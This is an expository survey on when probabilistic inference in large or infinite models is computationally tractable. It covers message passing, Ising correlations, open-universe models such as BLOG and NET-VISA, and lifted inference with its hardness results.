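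A short program can still need a lot of working memory. When the recursion for f(4) reaches zero, four unfinished calls are waiting for an answer, and for f(*n*) there are *n*. We can avoid this by rewriting the function with an accumulator, a running total that starts at 1. The computer multiplies it by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n*, and has only one unfinished call however large *n* is. The total itself still grows, and the factorial of 1,000 has 2,568 digits. The two programs are about equally short, so description length doesn't reflect the difference in how much memory they need.

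An agent can also save memory by discarding results and recomputing them later, but this can take much more computation. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. A simple recursive program makes about 2.7 million calls to find the thirtieth number because it recomputes the same earlier numbers repeatedly. If it stores its results, it computes each number only once.

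It's often best to store some of the results and recompute the rest. Suppose an agent has tracked a machine for a million steps and now wants to revise its beliefs about every earlier step, which requires its earlier results in reverse order. Storing them all takes a million slots, while recomputing each one from the beginning takes about 500 billion steps. If the agent stores every thousandth result and rebuilds the results in between, one stretch at a time, it needs about 2,000 slots and two million steps.

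Pfeffer and colleagues found that their algorithm could expand the same variables repeatedly, making the work grow exponentially, unless it stored which variables depended on which. When they tried a sampling method on a grammar with infinitely long sentences, it created more than five million random variables and ran out of memory.

Stored results can also become outdated. Wentworth and Lorell note that if an agent updates only some of its stored beliefs and values, the updated ones may contradict the rest. The agent can find these contradictions by checking neighbouring values against each other, but fixing them may take a lot of further calculation.

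### Do updates die out quickly?

Wentworth and Lorell conjecture that a new observation rarely changes the probability of everything in the model, though in principle it could. For example, someone who sees a bird fly past the office learns nothing about the price of petrol. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent that updates by some form of message passing, and they expect the messages to fade out before reaching most submodels. They don't have an algorithm for doing this in large models.

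In ordinary message passing, the computer works out a message in each direction along every link between two variables. The message from *i* to *j* has one number for each possible value of *j*, and it summarizes all the evidence on *i*'s side of the link:

$$m_{i \to j}(x_j) \propto \sum_{x_i} \phi_i(x_i)\, \psi_{ij}(x_i, x_j) \prod_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}(x_i)$$

Here φ is the evidence about *i* itself, ψ measures how well the two values fit together, and the product covers the messages from *i*'s other neighbours. If the links form a tree, two messages per link are enough to compute the exact probability of every variable.

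We can test the conjecture on the Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets. Each site in the magnet points up or down, and neighbouring sites tend to agree. Each pair of neighbours that agrees multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^(J/kT), and each pair that disagrees divides it by the same factor, where J is the strength of the interaction, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

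If the sites form a chain, the correlation between two sites that are *r* steps apart is tanh(J/kT)ʳ. At J/kT = 0.55, neighbours agree about 75% of the time and the correlation halves with every step, falling to about 0.001 after ten. If an agent learns that one site points up, the probability that a site ten steps away also points up rises only from 50% to 50.05%, so the agent could usually stop there. If neighbours agree 99.5% of the time, the correlation takes nearly 700 steps to fall to 0.001. The conjecture is right that updates in a chain die out, but they may do so slowly.

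In two dimensions, correlations may not die out at all. On a large square grid with J/kT still at 0.55, Lars Onsager's exact formula implies that the correlation stays above about 0.91 at any distance. The correlation stays above some positive value at every temperature below a critical one, where J/kT is about 0.44. Above the critical temperature it falls exponentially with distance, as *Lectures on the Ising and Potts models on the hypercubic lattice* (2017) explains.

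Ernst Ising had conjectured that there was no such long-range order in two dimensions. *The Ising model* (2025) recounts Rudolf Peierls's 1936 argument against this. If every site at the edge of the grid points up and a site in the middle points down, a closed curve must separate a region around that site from the edge, and neighbours on opposite sides of the curve disagree. Flipping every site inside the curve would remove those disagreements, so each unit of the curve's length makes the arrangement less probable by a factor of e^(2J/kT).

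The number of possible curve shapes grows by a factor of at most about three per unit of length, but at low temperatures the penalty outweighs this growth. *Three lectures on random proper colorings of $\mathbb{Z}^d$* (2020) proves that, if the temperature is low enough, any given site points down with probability at most 1/4, however far away the edge is. The argument fails for a chain because two disagreements are enough to cut off a stretch of any length.

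The persistent correlation comes from whether the magnet as a whole points mostly up or mostly down. If the agent adds a variable for this overall direction, the remaining correlations fade with distance. Wentworth and Lorell also expect agents to use such summary variables, so their conjecture depends on both the world and the agent's choice of variables. But one summary variable isn't always enough. At the critical temperature, correlations fall as the inverse fourth root of distance, so going 10,000 times further reduces them only tenfold.

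Long-range dependence can also make calculation harder. In a related model, *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2010) connects the point where such dependence becomes possible with the point where even approximate answers become hard to compute in the worst case.

### Local rules can fit more than one world

In an infinite model, the rules may not determine the answer. Singla and Domingos (2012), in *Markov Logic in Infinite Domains*, study models whose rules are weighted logical statements, such as "neighbouring sites point the same way". The larger the weight, the more strongly the model favours arrangements in which the statement holds. They prove that if every variable interacts with only finitely many others, at least one distribution over the infinite world fits all the rules.

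Without that condition, there may be no probability distribution that fits the rules. For example, suppose exactly one person loves Anna, out of infinitely many people whom the rules treat alike. Each person must then have the same probability of being the one who loves her. These probabilities have to add up to one, but they add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise.

Several distributions may also fit the same local rules. On an infinite square grid with J/kT = 0.55, about 98% of the sites point up in one such distribution and about 2% do in another. Any mixture of the two fits as well. An agent that has stored only the local rules cannot work out how likely a site is to point up, however long it calculates, so it must also store something about the magnet as a whole.

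Singla and Domingos show that a model has a single distribution if each variable's interactions with its neighbours sum to less than 2. On the square grid, this test requires J/kT to be below 0.25. The grid has only one distribution up to about 0.44, so a model can fail the test and still have a single distribution.

Causal diagrams avoid the problem if every variable has finitely many ancestors. An agent can then start with the variables that have no parents and work forward, and Singla and Domingos cite a proof that the distribution is unique. The factorial diagram has this property if we lay it out from f(0) upwards, but the program in which each variable copies the next does not. That program's only rule is satisfied both when every variable is true and when every variable is false, which explains why Pfeffer and colleagues could never narrow their bounds.

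### Message passing on graphs with loops

Most useful models contain loops if we ignore the direction of the arrows. In the medical diagram, one loop runs from the season to flu to congestion to hay fever and back to the season. Evidence can travel around a loop back to where it started, and message passing then counts it again as if it were new. Engineers still use message passing on graphs with loops because it works well for decoding error-correcting codes.

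Tatikonda and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation and Gibbs Measures*, analyse loopy belief propagation by unwrapping the graph into a tree. Each path through the graph that never immediately turns back becomes a separate branch, so the same variable appears many times. Passing messages for *n* rounds on the original graph gives the exact answer for a tree of depth *n*.

If only one distribution fits the infinite tree, the messages always settle, whatever their starting values. Interactions that total less than 2 are enough to guarantee this. Under a stricter version of that condition, the error shrinks by a factor of at least e each round, which is the kind of quick convergence Wentworth and Lorell hope for. If the messages never settle, more than one distribution must fit the tree. Tatikonda and Jordan explain the oscillation in some runs as jumps between different solutions.

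An agent's messages can settle on a wrong answer with no sign of the error. On a large square grid that wraps around at its edges, with J/kT = 0.4, nothing favours up over down, so each site points up with probability 50%. But if the starting messages lean slightly towards up, repeating the update rule gives a probability of about 87%. The unwrapped tree has several distributions once J/kT exceeds about 0.35, whereas the grid still has only one at 0.4.

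### Comparing choices without calculating everything

Wentworth and Lorell's other conjecture concerns decisions. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. They point out that it doesn't need to know that value for any option. Someone choosing between two lunches needs only the difference, and most of what they care about will be the same either way. If the utility *U* is a sum of parts, the difference between options *a* and *b* is

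$$\sum_i \big( E[U_i \mid do(a)] - E[U_i \mid do(b)] \big)$$

and every part that the choice doesn't influence contributes zero.

Shachter's work supports this for finite diagrams. When his algorithm analyses a decision, it uses only the parts of the utility that the decision can influence. In one of his examples, a person pays for an experiment and then chooses an action whose benefit depends on an uncertain state of the world. If she will see that state before she acts, the experiment can't help her. As long as her total value is the benefit minus the cost, she can tell without any probabilities that she should pick the cheapest design, though she would need them to calculate her expected total value.

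The shortcut works less well if the utility isn't a sum of separate parts. Suppose someone cares mainly about whether she can pay the rent at the end of the month. Then whether a £10 lunch matters depends on her savings, her wages and all her other bills, even though the lunch doesn't affect any of them.

A choice can also have effects that never fade. Buying one lunch instead of another disturbs the air slightly and may eventually change the weather. This doesn't undermine the conjecture, because only differences in expectation count, and the buyer has no reason to expect better weather from either lunch. Foreseeable lasting effects are a more serious problem. For example, cutting down an old tree makes a predictable difference for decades.

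The agent also has to know when it can stop calculating. D-separation identifies the parts of the model where a choice makes no difference, but most remote effects are tiny rather than zero. To be sure of its choice, the agent needs an upper limit on the total effect of everything it hasn't calculated. If one lunch is ahead by five units of utility and the remaining effects can change the difference by at most two, the agent can safely choose it. Without such a limit, an agent that stops early is only assuming that the remaining effects are small.

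## What if the agent does not know how many things exist?

An agent can leave most of a diagram uncomputed, but so far its program has always determined which variables the diagram contains. Often the agent doesn't know which variables to include. For example, a radar operator can't list all the aircraft in her area, because some may not have appeared on her screen.

*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a programming language for worlds with an unknown number of objects. In one of its examples, an unknown number of aircraft fly through an area covered by radar. On each scan, the radar detects most of the aircraft and shows a blip at roughly the position of each one it detects. It also shows some blips that come from no aircraft, and all the blips look the same. The operator wants to know how many aircraft there are and where each one is heading.

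*Probabilistic Programming Concepts* explains that BLOG, short for Bayesian Logic, drops two common assumptions. The closed-world assumption is that the agent knows every object in advance. The unique-names assumption is that different names always refer to different objects. The operator can't rely on either, because there may be aircraft she hasn't seen, and the blip she called A a minute ago may have come from the same aircraft as the one she now calls B.

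### Objects first, then their properties

A BLOG program describes how a possible world could come about. In simplified notation, the radar program looks like this:

```
number of aircraft ~ Poisson(10)
for each aircraft a:
    position(a, 0) ~ anywhere in the area
    position(a, t) ~ near position(a, t-1)
for each aircraft a and time t:
    with probability 0.8, create a blip b with source(b) = a
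for each time t:
    create Poisson(1) blips with no source
for each blip b at time t:
    reading(b) ~ near position(source(b), t), or anywhere if no source
```

A run first draws the number of aircraft and then gives each one a path. The aircraft generate blips, so the number of objects of one type can depend on objects the run has already created. The Poisson distribution gives probabilities for a count with no upper limit. If its mean is 10, the probability of exactly ten aircraft is about 12.5%, and the probability of more than twenty is about 0.16%.

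Because the number of aircraft has no upper limit, these few lines define infinitely many variables. Every run contains a finite number of aircraft, but the model needs a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft in case there is one. Ibeling and Icard, whose causal models also allow infinitely many variables, suggest giving that variable the value "undefined" if there is no 77th aircraft.

The last line of the program is difficult to represent in an ordinary causal diagram. A blip could come from any aircraft, so its reading would need an arrow from the position of each of infinitely many aircraft. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) solve this in *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* by labelling each arrow with a condition under which it is active. The arrow from aircraft 7's position to the reading of blip *b* is active only if source(*b*) is aircraft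 7. A blip has at most one source, so at most one of these arrows is active in any run.

Such a diagram may contain cycles. If two aircraft fly in formation, the follower's position depends on the leader's. An agent that doesn't know which aircraft is leading needs an arrow in each direction, but only one arrow is active at a time.

In each run, tracing the active arrows backwards from any variable must never lead back to that variable, continue forever, or reach a variable with infinitely many active arrows into it. Each variable then has finitely many active ancestors. The radar program meets this condition because a reading depends only on its source and on that aircraft's path back to time 0. The earlier program in which each variable copies the next one violates it because the chain of copies never ends. *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (2018) proves that a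 BLOG model defines a single distribution if its network is well-founded, a condition that rules out chains of causes with no beginning.

### Aircraft that the radar has missed

Suppose there are no false alarms and we look at one scan. The number of aircraft is Poisson with mean 10, and the radar detects each one independently with probability 0.8. The probability that it detects *d* aircraft and misses *u* is

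$$e^{-10}\frac{10^{d+u}}{(d+u)!}\cdot\frac{(d+u)!}{d!\,u!}\,0.8^d\,0.2^u = \left(e^{-8}\frac{8^d}{d!}\right)\left(e^{-2}\frac{2^u}{u!}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the product of a Poisson distribution with mean 8 and one with mean 2. So the number of unseen aircraft is Poisson with mean 2, however many the radar has detected. An operator expects two more aircraft whether the radar shows three blips or fifteen.

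There could be any number of unseen aircraft, including none, and each could be anywhere the radar covers. The agent summarizes all these possibilities by remembering the number 2. It can also update this number easily. If an average of one new aircraft enters the area before the next scan and none leave, the expected number still unseen after that scan is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6.

One number is enough only because the agent knows the average traffic. Suppose instead that half of all days are quiet, with a mean of 5 aircraft, and half are busy, with a mean of 20. An operator who sees four blips can be almost sure the day is quiet, and expects about one unseen aircraft. If she sees twelve, she expects about four unseen aircraft. The agent then also has to store the probability that the day is busy. If mountains hide part of the area, it also needs a separate mean for each region, but this is still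 a short summary.

These summaries work because the unseen aircraft are interchangeable. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) formalizes this by requiring that reordering the unknown objects leave the probability of the world unchanged. An agent with such a model can ask whether any unseen aircraft is near the airport, but it can't ask about a particular one.

Logical rules allow a similar saving. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) uses a few generic names to stand for all the unknown objects, as many as the largest number of nested "for every" and "there is" phrases in any one rule. A rule about every pair of aircraft has two such phrases, so an agent that knows of ten aircraft adds two generic names and checks 12 × 12 = 144 combinations instead of infinitely many.

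### Which blip came from which aircraft?

Aircraft stop being interchangeable once the radar has detected them, because each has its own readings. Suppose the radar detects the same ten aircraft on two scans. The first blip on the second scan could match any of the ten earlier blips, the next could match any of the remaining nine, and so on, so there are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways to match the blips. With a third scan there are about 13 trillion. If each scan may have missed some aircraft, there are about 235 million ways to match just two scans with ten blips each.

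Engineers call this problem data association. It gets harder as the aircraft move farther between scans relative to the distances between them. Suppose two aircraft were at 0 km and 10 km along a line, and the next scan shows blips at 4 km and 6 km. Either each aircraft moved 4 km towards the other, or they passed each other and each moved 6 km. If movements between scans follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 km, the first explanation has a probability of 69%. With a standard deviation of 2 km, its probability is 99.3%, and the agent can usually ignore the alternative.

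For two scans, a computer can quickly find the most probable arrangement, even with hundreds of aircraft. But to get the exact probability that two blips share a source, it has to add up the probabilities of all the arrangements that pair them. The best general methods for this take roughly twice as long for each extra aircraft. With three or more scans, even finding the most probable arrangement is NP-hard in general.

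The agent often can't pick one arrangement and forget the others. If one of the two aircraft has reported an engine fire, the 31% chance that they passed each other matters to the rescue crew.

### Sampling partly specified worlds

An agent can estimate probabilities from random samples instead of going through every arrangement. It could never finish a complete sample of a world with infinitely many variables, but a partial world is enough, one that gives values only to the variables in the question and the observations and to their active ancestors.

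In an example from *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, an urn contains a Poisson number of balls with mean 6. Each ball is blue or green with equal probability. Someone draws a ball, reports its colour and puts it back, then does the same again. If she reports the wrong colour 20% of the time, how likely is it that she drew the same ball twice?

To sample a partial world, the computer might choose eight as the number of balls in the urn, then pick ball 3 for the first draw and ball 5 for the second. It chooses colours for those two balls and leaves the other six without any. It then weights the sample by how likely those colours are to produce the two reports. After many samples, the weighted average approaches the right answer. This problem is small enough that we can also calculate the exact probability that she drew the same ball twice. It is about 21% before we hear the reports, 26% if both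 are "blue", and 14% if they differ.

This method works badly with many precise observations, because random guesses about ten aircraft will almost never match ten radar readings. Gibbs sampling instead starts with one world that fits the observations and repeatedly redraws one variable given the current values of the others. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, extended it to partial worlds whose structure can change. For example, if the computer changes a blip's source from aircraft 3 to aircraft 7, the partial world needs a position for aircraft 7 and may no longer need one for aircraft 3. They proved their algorithm correct, and it ran much faster than existing methods on several test problems.

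A correct sampler can still be slow. If each aircraft produces at most one blip per scan, a sampler that changes the source of one blip at a time can't swap the sources of two blips without first assigning one blip to a third aircraft. That intermediate world may be so improbable that the sampler rarely reaches it.

### Finding earthquakes and explosions

Seismologists who monitor the ban on nuclear tests face the radar problem on a global scale. Software at a data centre in Vienna turns recordings from their network's roughly 120 seismic stations into a list of arrivals, the moments when a wave seems to have reached a station. As many as 90% of these arrivals are false, and the computer has to work out which of the others came from the same earthquake or explosion.

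*NET-VISA*, by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, presents a probabilistic model for this task. *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, by Arora, classes it as an open-universe model because the number of events is unknown. In the model, events occur at random, at an average of 4.6 per hour. The model places 99.9% of the probability for an event's location near the sites of past events and spreads the rest evenly over the Earth, since an explosion could happen anywhere. Each event can produce 14 types of wave, and each station detects each type with a probability that depends on the event's size, depth and distance. The model also covers false arrivals and the extra arrivals that the tail of a wave often triggers.

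Stations that detect nothing also provide evidence. If a station would detect a given explosion 90% of the time but records nothing, the odds that the explosion happened fall about tenfold. The older methods ignored these stations when locating an event.

NET-VISA searches for the single most probable set of events. It proposes events that could explain some of the arrivals, reassigns arrivals between events, adjusts the events' locations, and deletes any event if the explanation is more probable without it. In tests, this search was faster and more accurate than simple sampling methods. It handles the data in 30-minute windows and stops revising events once they are old enough, so it doesn't have to reconsider the whole past. However, it keeps no probabilities for the explanations it rejects.

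Arora and colleagues compared NET-VISA with Global Association, the data centre's existing system, on a week containing 832 events that human analysts had identified. NET-VISA found 88.5% of them and Global Association found 69.7%, so NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events, and it did so without reporting more false ones. The average location error was similar, at 97 km for NET-VISA and 99 km for Global Association. The improvement was greatest for the smallest events, those of magnitude 2 to 3, though there were only 36 of them. NET-VISA found 89% of these and Global Association found 50%. Among events with all the detecting stations on one side, NET-VISA found 77% and Global Association found 49%.

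The analysts' list was incomplete. Another catalogue, based on many more stations, listed 132 events in the continental United States that week. NET-VISA found 14% of these, while the analysts found 3%.

The data centre also ran its own three-month test, in which NET-VISA matched 6,814 of 7,898 reviewed events and Global Association matched 5,921. About half of the events that each system reported matched no reviewed event. The aftershocks of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake were a harder test because they violate the model's assumption that events are independent. NET-VISA still matched 862 of 1,078 events, compared with 747 for Global Association, but it needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up.

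Since January 2018, analysts at the centre have checked NET-VISA's additional events after reviewing the list from Global Association. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events in the centre's reviewed bulletin, while Global Association found 70%. In the 1,200 days after analysts began using NET-VISA, they recorded 4.6% more events than in an equally long period before, or about seven more per day. Other changes may have contributed to the increase. NET-VISA had not replaced Global Association at that stage, and Miljanovic Tamarit (2023) reported in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* that the centre was still developing NET-VISA.

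### Unlimited kinds of thing

The radar operator doesn't know how many aircraft there are, but she knows what an aircraft is. A naturalist who collects insects on an unexplored island doesn't know how many species she will find. The Dirichlet process, which the statistician Thomas Ferguson introduced in 1973, is a model with an unlimited number of kinds. A positive number α, the concentration parameter, controls how often new kinds turn up. After *n* observations,

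$$P(\text{new kind}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}, \qquad P(\text{a kind seen } m \text{ times}) = \frac{m}{\alpha+n}$$

If α is 1, the first insect is always a new species, the second is new with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of species among 1,000 insects is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Among a million insects it is only about 14.4.

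The agent stores a count and a description for each species it has seen, and α accounts for the infinitely many others. It draws a species' properties when it sees the first specimen and stores them for reuse, as a memoized function does. Its memory therefore grows with the number of species it has seen rather than the number that could exist.

How fast the number of kinds grows depends on the world. With α = 10, the agent expects about 47 species among 1,000 insects. In a related model, the Pitman–Yor process, the number of kinds can grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations. One version gives about 69 kinds after 1,000 observations and over 2,200 after a million. This growth better fits the vocabulary of a large library, where rare words keep appearing.

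The naturalist may also be unable to tell which insects belong to the same species. There are 115,975 ways to sort just ten insects into groups, so she faces the same kind of problem as the radar operator matching blips.

The Dirichlet process creates new kinds, but their properties all come from the same rule. If the rule generates only wing lengths and colours, every new species will be another combination of the two. If an agent discovers that some of its insects communicate by scent, it needs a new program, which it might learn from experience or have a language model write on demand.

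## Does a short model make reasoning cheap?

The radar operator can summarize all the aircraft she hasn't seen in one number because they are interchangeable. Interchangeability can also make much larger populations manageable. Suppose an agent wants to model which of 1,000 people smoke. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible sets of smokers, and a full table needs a probability for each. If the people are interchangeable, any two sets of the same size are equally likely, so the agent only has to store 1,001 numbers, one for the probability of each possible number of smokers from 0 to 1,000. If the probability that exactly 300 people smoke is 2%, that 2% is divided equally among all possible groups of 300.

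Statisticians call variables with this symmetry exchangeable. They can still depend on each other. Learning that Ann smokes may raise the probability that Bob does, as long as it raises the probability equally for everyone else. In *Tractability through Exchangeability*, Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014) use this kind of symmetry to explain why inference can be fast in some models with millions of variables that are too heavily interconnected for missing arrows to be the reason.

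But a model can be short without having this kind of symmetry. Some short programs define distributions for which no fast algorithm can answer every question, and for a few of them, no algorithm can, however long it runs.

### Counting smokers instead of naming them

Lifted inference treats interchangeable objects as a group instead of one at a time. David Poole introduced the first such algorithm in 2003, according to *Lifted Model Construction under Approximate Commutativity* (2026). The field's standard example is a small world of friends and smokers with one weighted rule: for any two people *x* and *y*, if *x* smokes and considers *y* a friend, then *y* smokes. Suppose each pair for which the rule holds makes a world three times as probable.

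With 1,000 people, this model has 1,000 variables for smoking and a million for friendship, because it has one for every ordered pair, including each person paired with themselves. The number of possible worlds has more than 300,000 digits. A lifted algorithm avoids listing them by first fixing the number of smokers, *k*. The rule can fail only if *x* smokes and *y* doesn't, and there are *k*(1,000 − *k*) such pairs. For each of them, friendship breaks the rule and gets weight 1, while no friendship gets weight 3, which makes 4 in total. For every other pair the rule holds either way, and the total is 3 + 3 = 6. Once we know who smokes, the friendships don't affect each other, so we can multiply their totals. For *n* people,

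$$P(k \text{ smokers}) \propto \binom{n}{k}\, 4^{\,k(n-k)}\; 6^{\,n^2-k(n-k)}$$

The computer adds up two kinds of friendship instead of a million, and then compares 1,001 values of *k*.

With ten people, the formula gives a 73% probability that either everyone smokes or nobody does. With 1,000 people and the same rule and weight, this is almost certain, because each person has 999 potential friends instead of nine. So an agent can't always reuse a rule with the same weight for a population of a different size.

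### Two placeholders or three

The friends-and-smokers rule mentions only two people at a time. *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2013) shows that if every rule has at most two placeholders, reasoning time grows only polynomially with the population. Researchers call such models domain-liftable.

The method sorts people into types according to their own properties, such as "smokes" and "doesn't smoke". For a given number of people of each type, every pair contributes a factor that depends only on the two types, and the computer adds up the results for all possible counts. Rules such as "everyone has a friend who smokes" need one more step, because they link each person to the whole population. The computer adds an artificial variable whose two values have weights 1 and −1, so that the contributions from worlds that break the rule cancel out.

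Later work has added rules about quantities. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment With Counting Quantifiers* (2020) covers statements such as "everyone has exactly three friends". *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (2026) also covers statements about remainders, such as "everyone has an even number of friends".

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take a very long time. Five yes-or-no properties make 32 types, and there are about 2 × 10⁵⁹ ways to divide 1,000 people among those types, counting only how many are in each. A lifted algorithm may therefore scale badly with the number of properties, even though it scales well with the population. *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) proves that if the rules can grow as well as the population, the problem is #P-complete even with two placeholders.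 It is then as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

Counting the worlds that obey a fixed set of rules can already be hard when the rules use three placeholders. Beame and colleagues construct such a set by describing a computation. Some of the rules put the objects in order, which takes three placeholders because if *a* comes before *b* and *b* comes before *c*, then *a* must come before *c*. The ordered objects can then represent moments in time and positions on a computer's tape, and further rules require the tape at each moment to follow from the tape at the moment before. Each world that obeys the rules records one successful run of a machine that can make choices, so the number of worlds is the number of successful runs multiplied by the number of ways to order the objects. A fast way to count worlds would therefore give a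 fast way to count successful runs, and the machine is general enough for its runs to represent every counting problem whose only input is the size of something.

Many rules with three placeholders are still easy. For example, if every part of a rule mentions the same placeholder *z*, the computer can solve the problem for one value of *z* and reuse the answer for the others. Beame and colleagues could not find the exact boundary between easy and hard rules. They report that many researchers expect some simple loops, such as "*x* lent money to *y*, *y* works for *z*, and *z* lives next to *x*", to be hard, but nobody had proved it.

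### Observations break the symmetry

An agent usually knows something about particular people. If it learns that 100 of the 1,000 people smoke and 200 don't, the other 700 are still interchangeable, so it has to consider only 701 possible numbers of smokers among them. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2013) explain in *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference* that observations about individuals' properties keep a domain-liftable model tractable in general, because they only split the population into more groups.

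Observations about pairs can slow reasoning much more. Suppose the agent learns exactly who is friends with whom, and all the friendships are mutual. Each pair of friends then makes a world three times as probable if they have the same habit as if they differ. If the friendships form a square grid, this is the Ising model again, with J/kT at about 0.55. In a real network, each person has a different set of friends, so hardly any two people are interchangeable.

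Observations can make reasoning hard even when the model's rule is simple. Suppose that if two people work together, at least one of them must be vaccinated. This rule has two placeholders, so a lifted algorithm can count the possible worlds quickly as long as its input doesn't specify who works with whom. But once an agent observes the whole network of colleagues, counting the permitted sets of vaccinated people means counting the network's vertex covers, which is #P-complete.

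Some facts about pairs are easy to use even when there are many of them. If a firm has 1,000 employees, a record of who has met whom contains a million entries. But if everyone in sales has met everyone in support, and no other pairs have met, the agent can replace the record with two lists of 1,000 entries each, one showing who is in sales and the other who is in support. More complicated records need several pairs of lists, and the smallest number of pairs of lists needed is called the record's Boolean rank. Van den Broeck and Darwiche prove that inference stays polynomial if this rank stays below a fixed limit.

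The computation needed for inference can grow exponentially with the rank. Ten pairs of lists allow over a million types of employee, so all 1,000 people could be of different types. But a high rank doesn't always make inference hard. The record of 500 married couples has rank 1,000, because no two marriages fit into the same pair of lists, yet an agent can reason about the couples easily because they are interchangeable.

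### Approximate symmetry

Real records usually have nearly the highest possible rank, so Van den Broeck and Darwiche suggest changing a few facts to make the rest more regular. In one of their examples, changing one fact from true to false lowers the rank of a record of 16 facts about four objects from three to two. Finding the best simplification is NP-hard, but data analysts have algorithms that work well in practice. *Mathematical and computational perspectives on the Boolean and binary rank* (2026) surveys several kinds.

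The rules may also be only approximately symmetric. Suppose an agent has estimated how likely Ann is to catch flu given which of her ten colleagues have it. If every colleague is equally infectious, only the number of sick colleagues matters, and 11 probabilities can replace 1,024. But estimates from data might give 30% when only Bob is sick and 31% when only Cat is. An exact method would have to treat Bob and Cat differently. *Lifted Model Construction under Approximate Commutativity* lets such values differ by up to a chosen amount, and proves an upper limit on the error this causes.

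An agent still needs to check that limit against the size of its model. If it changes 1,000 factors by 1% each, all in the same direction, the relative probability of two worlds can change by a factor of about 21,000.

Symmetry can also help when only part of a model has it. *Combining Local Symmetry Exploitation and Reinforcement Learning for Optimised Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows how to store a table compactly when some of its variables are interchangeable, and how to multiply tables and sum out variables in that compact form. A table for 20 interchangeable yes-or-no variables needs 21 entries instead of about a million. Combining small tables often produces large ones, so the compact form saves space during the calculation as well as in the stored model.

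### Sparse diagrams can be hard too

A model without symmetry may still have a sparse diagram, but sparseness doesn't guarantee fast answers. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in causal diagrams is NP-hard. An algorithm that did it quickly for every diagram could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

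The idea is to turn a logical puzzle into a diagram. The puzzle asks whether any choice of true and false for the letters satisfies a formula such as "(*A* or *B* or not *C*) and (not *A* or *C* or *D*)". In the diagram, each letter is a fair coin, and each bracket is a variable whose parents are the coins for its three letters. A chain of further variables goes through the brackets one by one and records whether all of them so far are true. The probability that the last variable in the chain is true equals the fraction of choices that satisfy the formula, which here is 12 of 16, or 75%. In a formula with hundreds of letters, finding out whether this probability is above zero means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution. No variable has more than three parents, so the diagram is as sparse as the one for 300 variables that fits in a few pages.

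Approximating a probability to within a factor of two is just as hard as computing it exactly, because the agent must still distinguish zero from a tiny positive number. But if the agent accepts an error of one percentage point and has observed nothing, it can run the program about 20,000 times and count how often the event happens.

Observations make this harder. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a probability given some observations is NP-hard even if the agent accepts errors of almost 50 percentage points. To see why, suppose the agent observes that the last variable in the chain is true and asks for the probability that *A* is true. If the approximate answer is at least 50%, the exact one is above zero, so some solution has *A* true. If it is below 50%, some solution has *A* false. The agent fixes *A* to that value and asks about *B*, then *C*, and so on. After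 one question for each letter, it has a solution, if there is one.

### Are the hard cases typical?

Cooper's proof shows that some diagrams are hard, but the ones an agent needs may be much easier, since many are close to being trees. Van den Broeck and Darwiche note that exact inference takes time proportional to the size of the model and exponential only in its treewidth, which measures how far the diagram is from a tree. A chain of any length has treewidth 1. A grid of 100 by 100 variables has treewidth 100, so the same methods may need a table with about 2¹⁰⁰ entries. In the friends-and-smokers model, treewidth grows with the population, but symmetry keeps inference fast. If correlations weaken with distance, the agent may also be able to ignore most of the diagram.

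The difficulty of inference also depends on what the agent observes. Suppose a machine runs exactly when all ten of its parts work. If we see it running, we know the state of every part, but if we see it stopped, 1,023 combinations of working and broken parts remain possible. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (Cozman and Mauá, 2016) proves that if every effect needs all of its causes, inference is fast as long as the agent only observes and asks about things that did happen. If the agent may also observe that something didn't happen, the problem becomes as hard as general inference.

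An agent that expects to ask many questions about the same diagram can do some of the work in advance. Cozman and Mauá cite a method by Darwiche and Provan that compiles a diagram into a structure that can be used to answer each later question in time proportional to the structure's size. But the structure can be exponentially larger than the diagram, so an agent with limited memory may not have room for it.

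Hard cases can also be common. A short, fast program can pick two random 1,000-bit prime numbers and multiply them. To work out the primes from the product, an agent has to factor a number of about 2,000 bits, and nobody has published a way to do that on ordinary computers in a practical amount of time. This is true of almost every product the program could generate. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) mention in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that, more generally, if a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse (a one-way function), it is also hard to sample the inputs that could have produced a given output.

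A short program often lets an agent predict effects from causes with little computation, because the agent can just run it, but inferring causes from effects can take much more.

### Short descriptions of enormous graphs

Cooper's diagrams are small enough to write out in full. A recursive program can describe a diagram far larger than itself, which can make inference exponentially harder still.

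Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis studied this effect for graphs in 1986. Suppose a graph has 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, each with its own 100-bit number. A circuit takes the numbers of two nodes and outputs whether a link joins them. The circuit may have only a few hundred parts, even though the graph is too large for anyone to write out.

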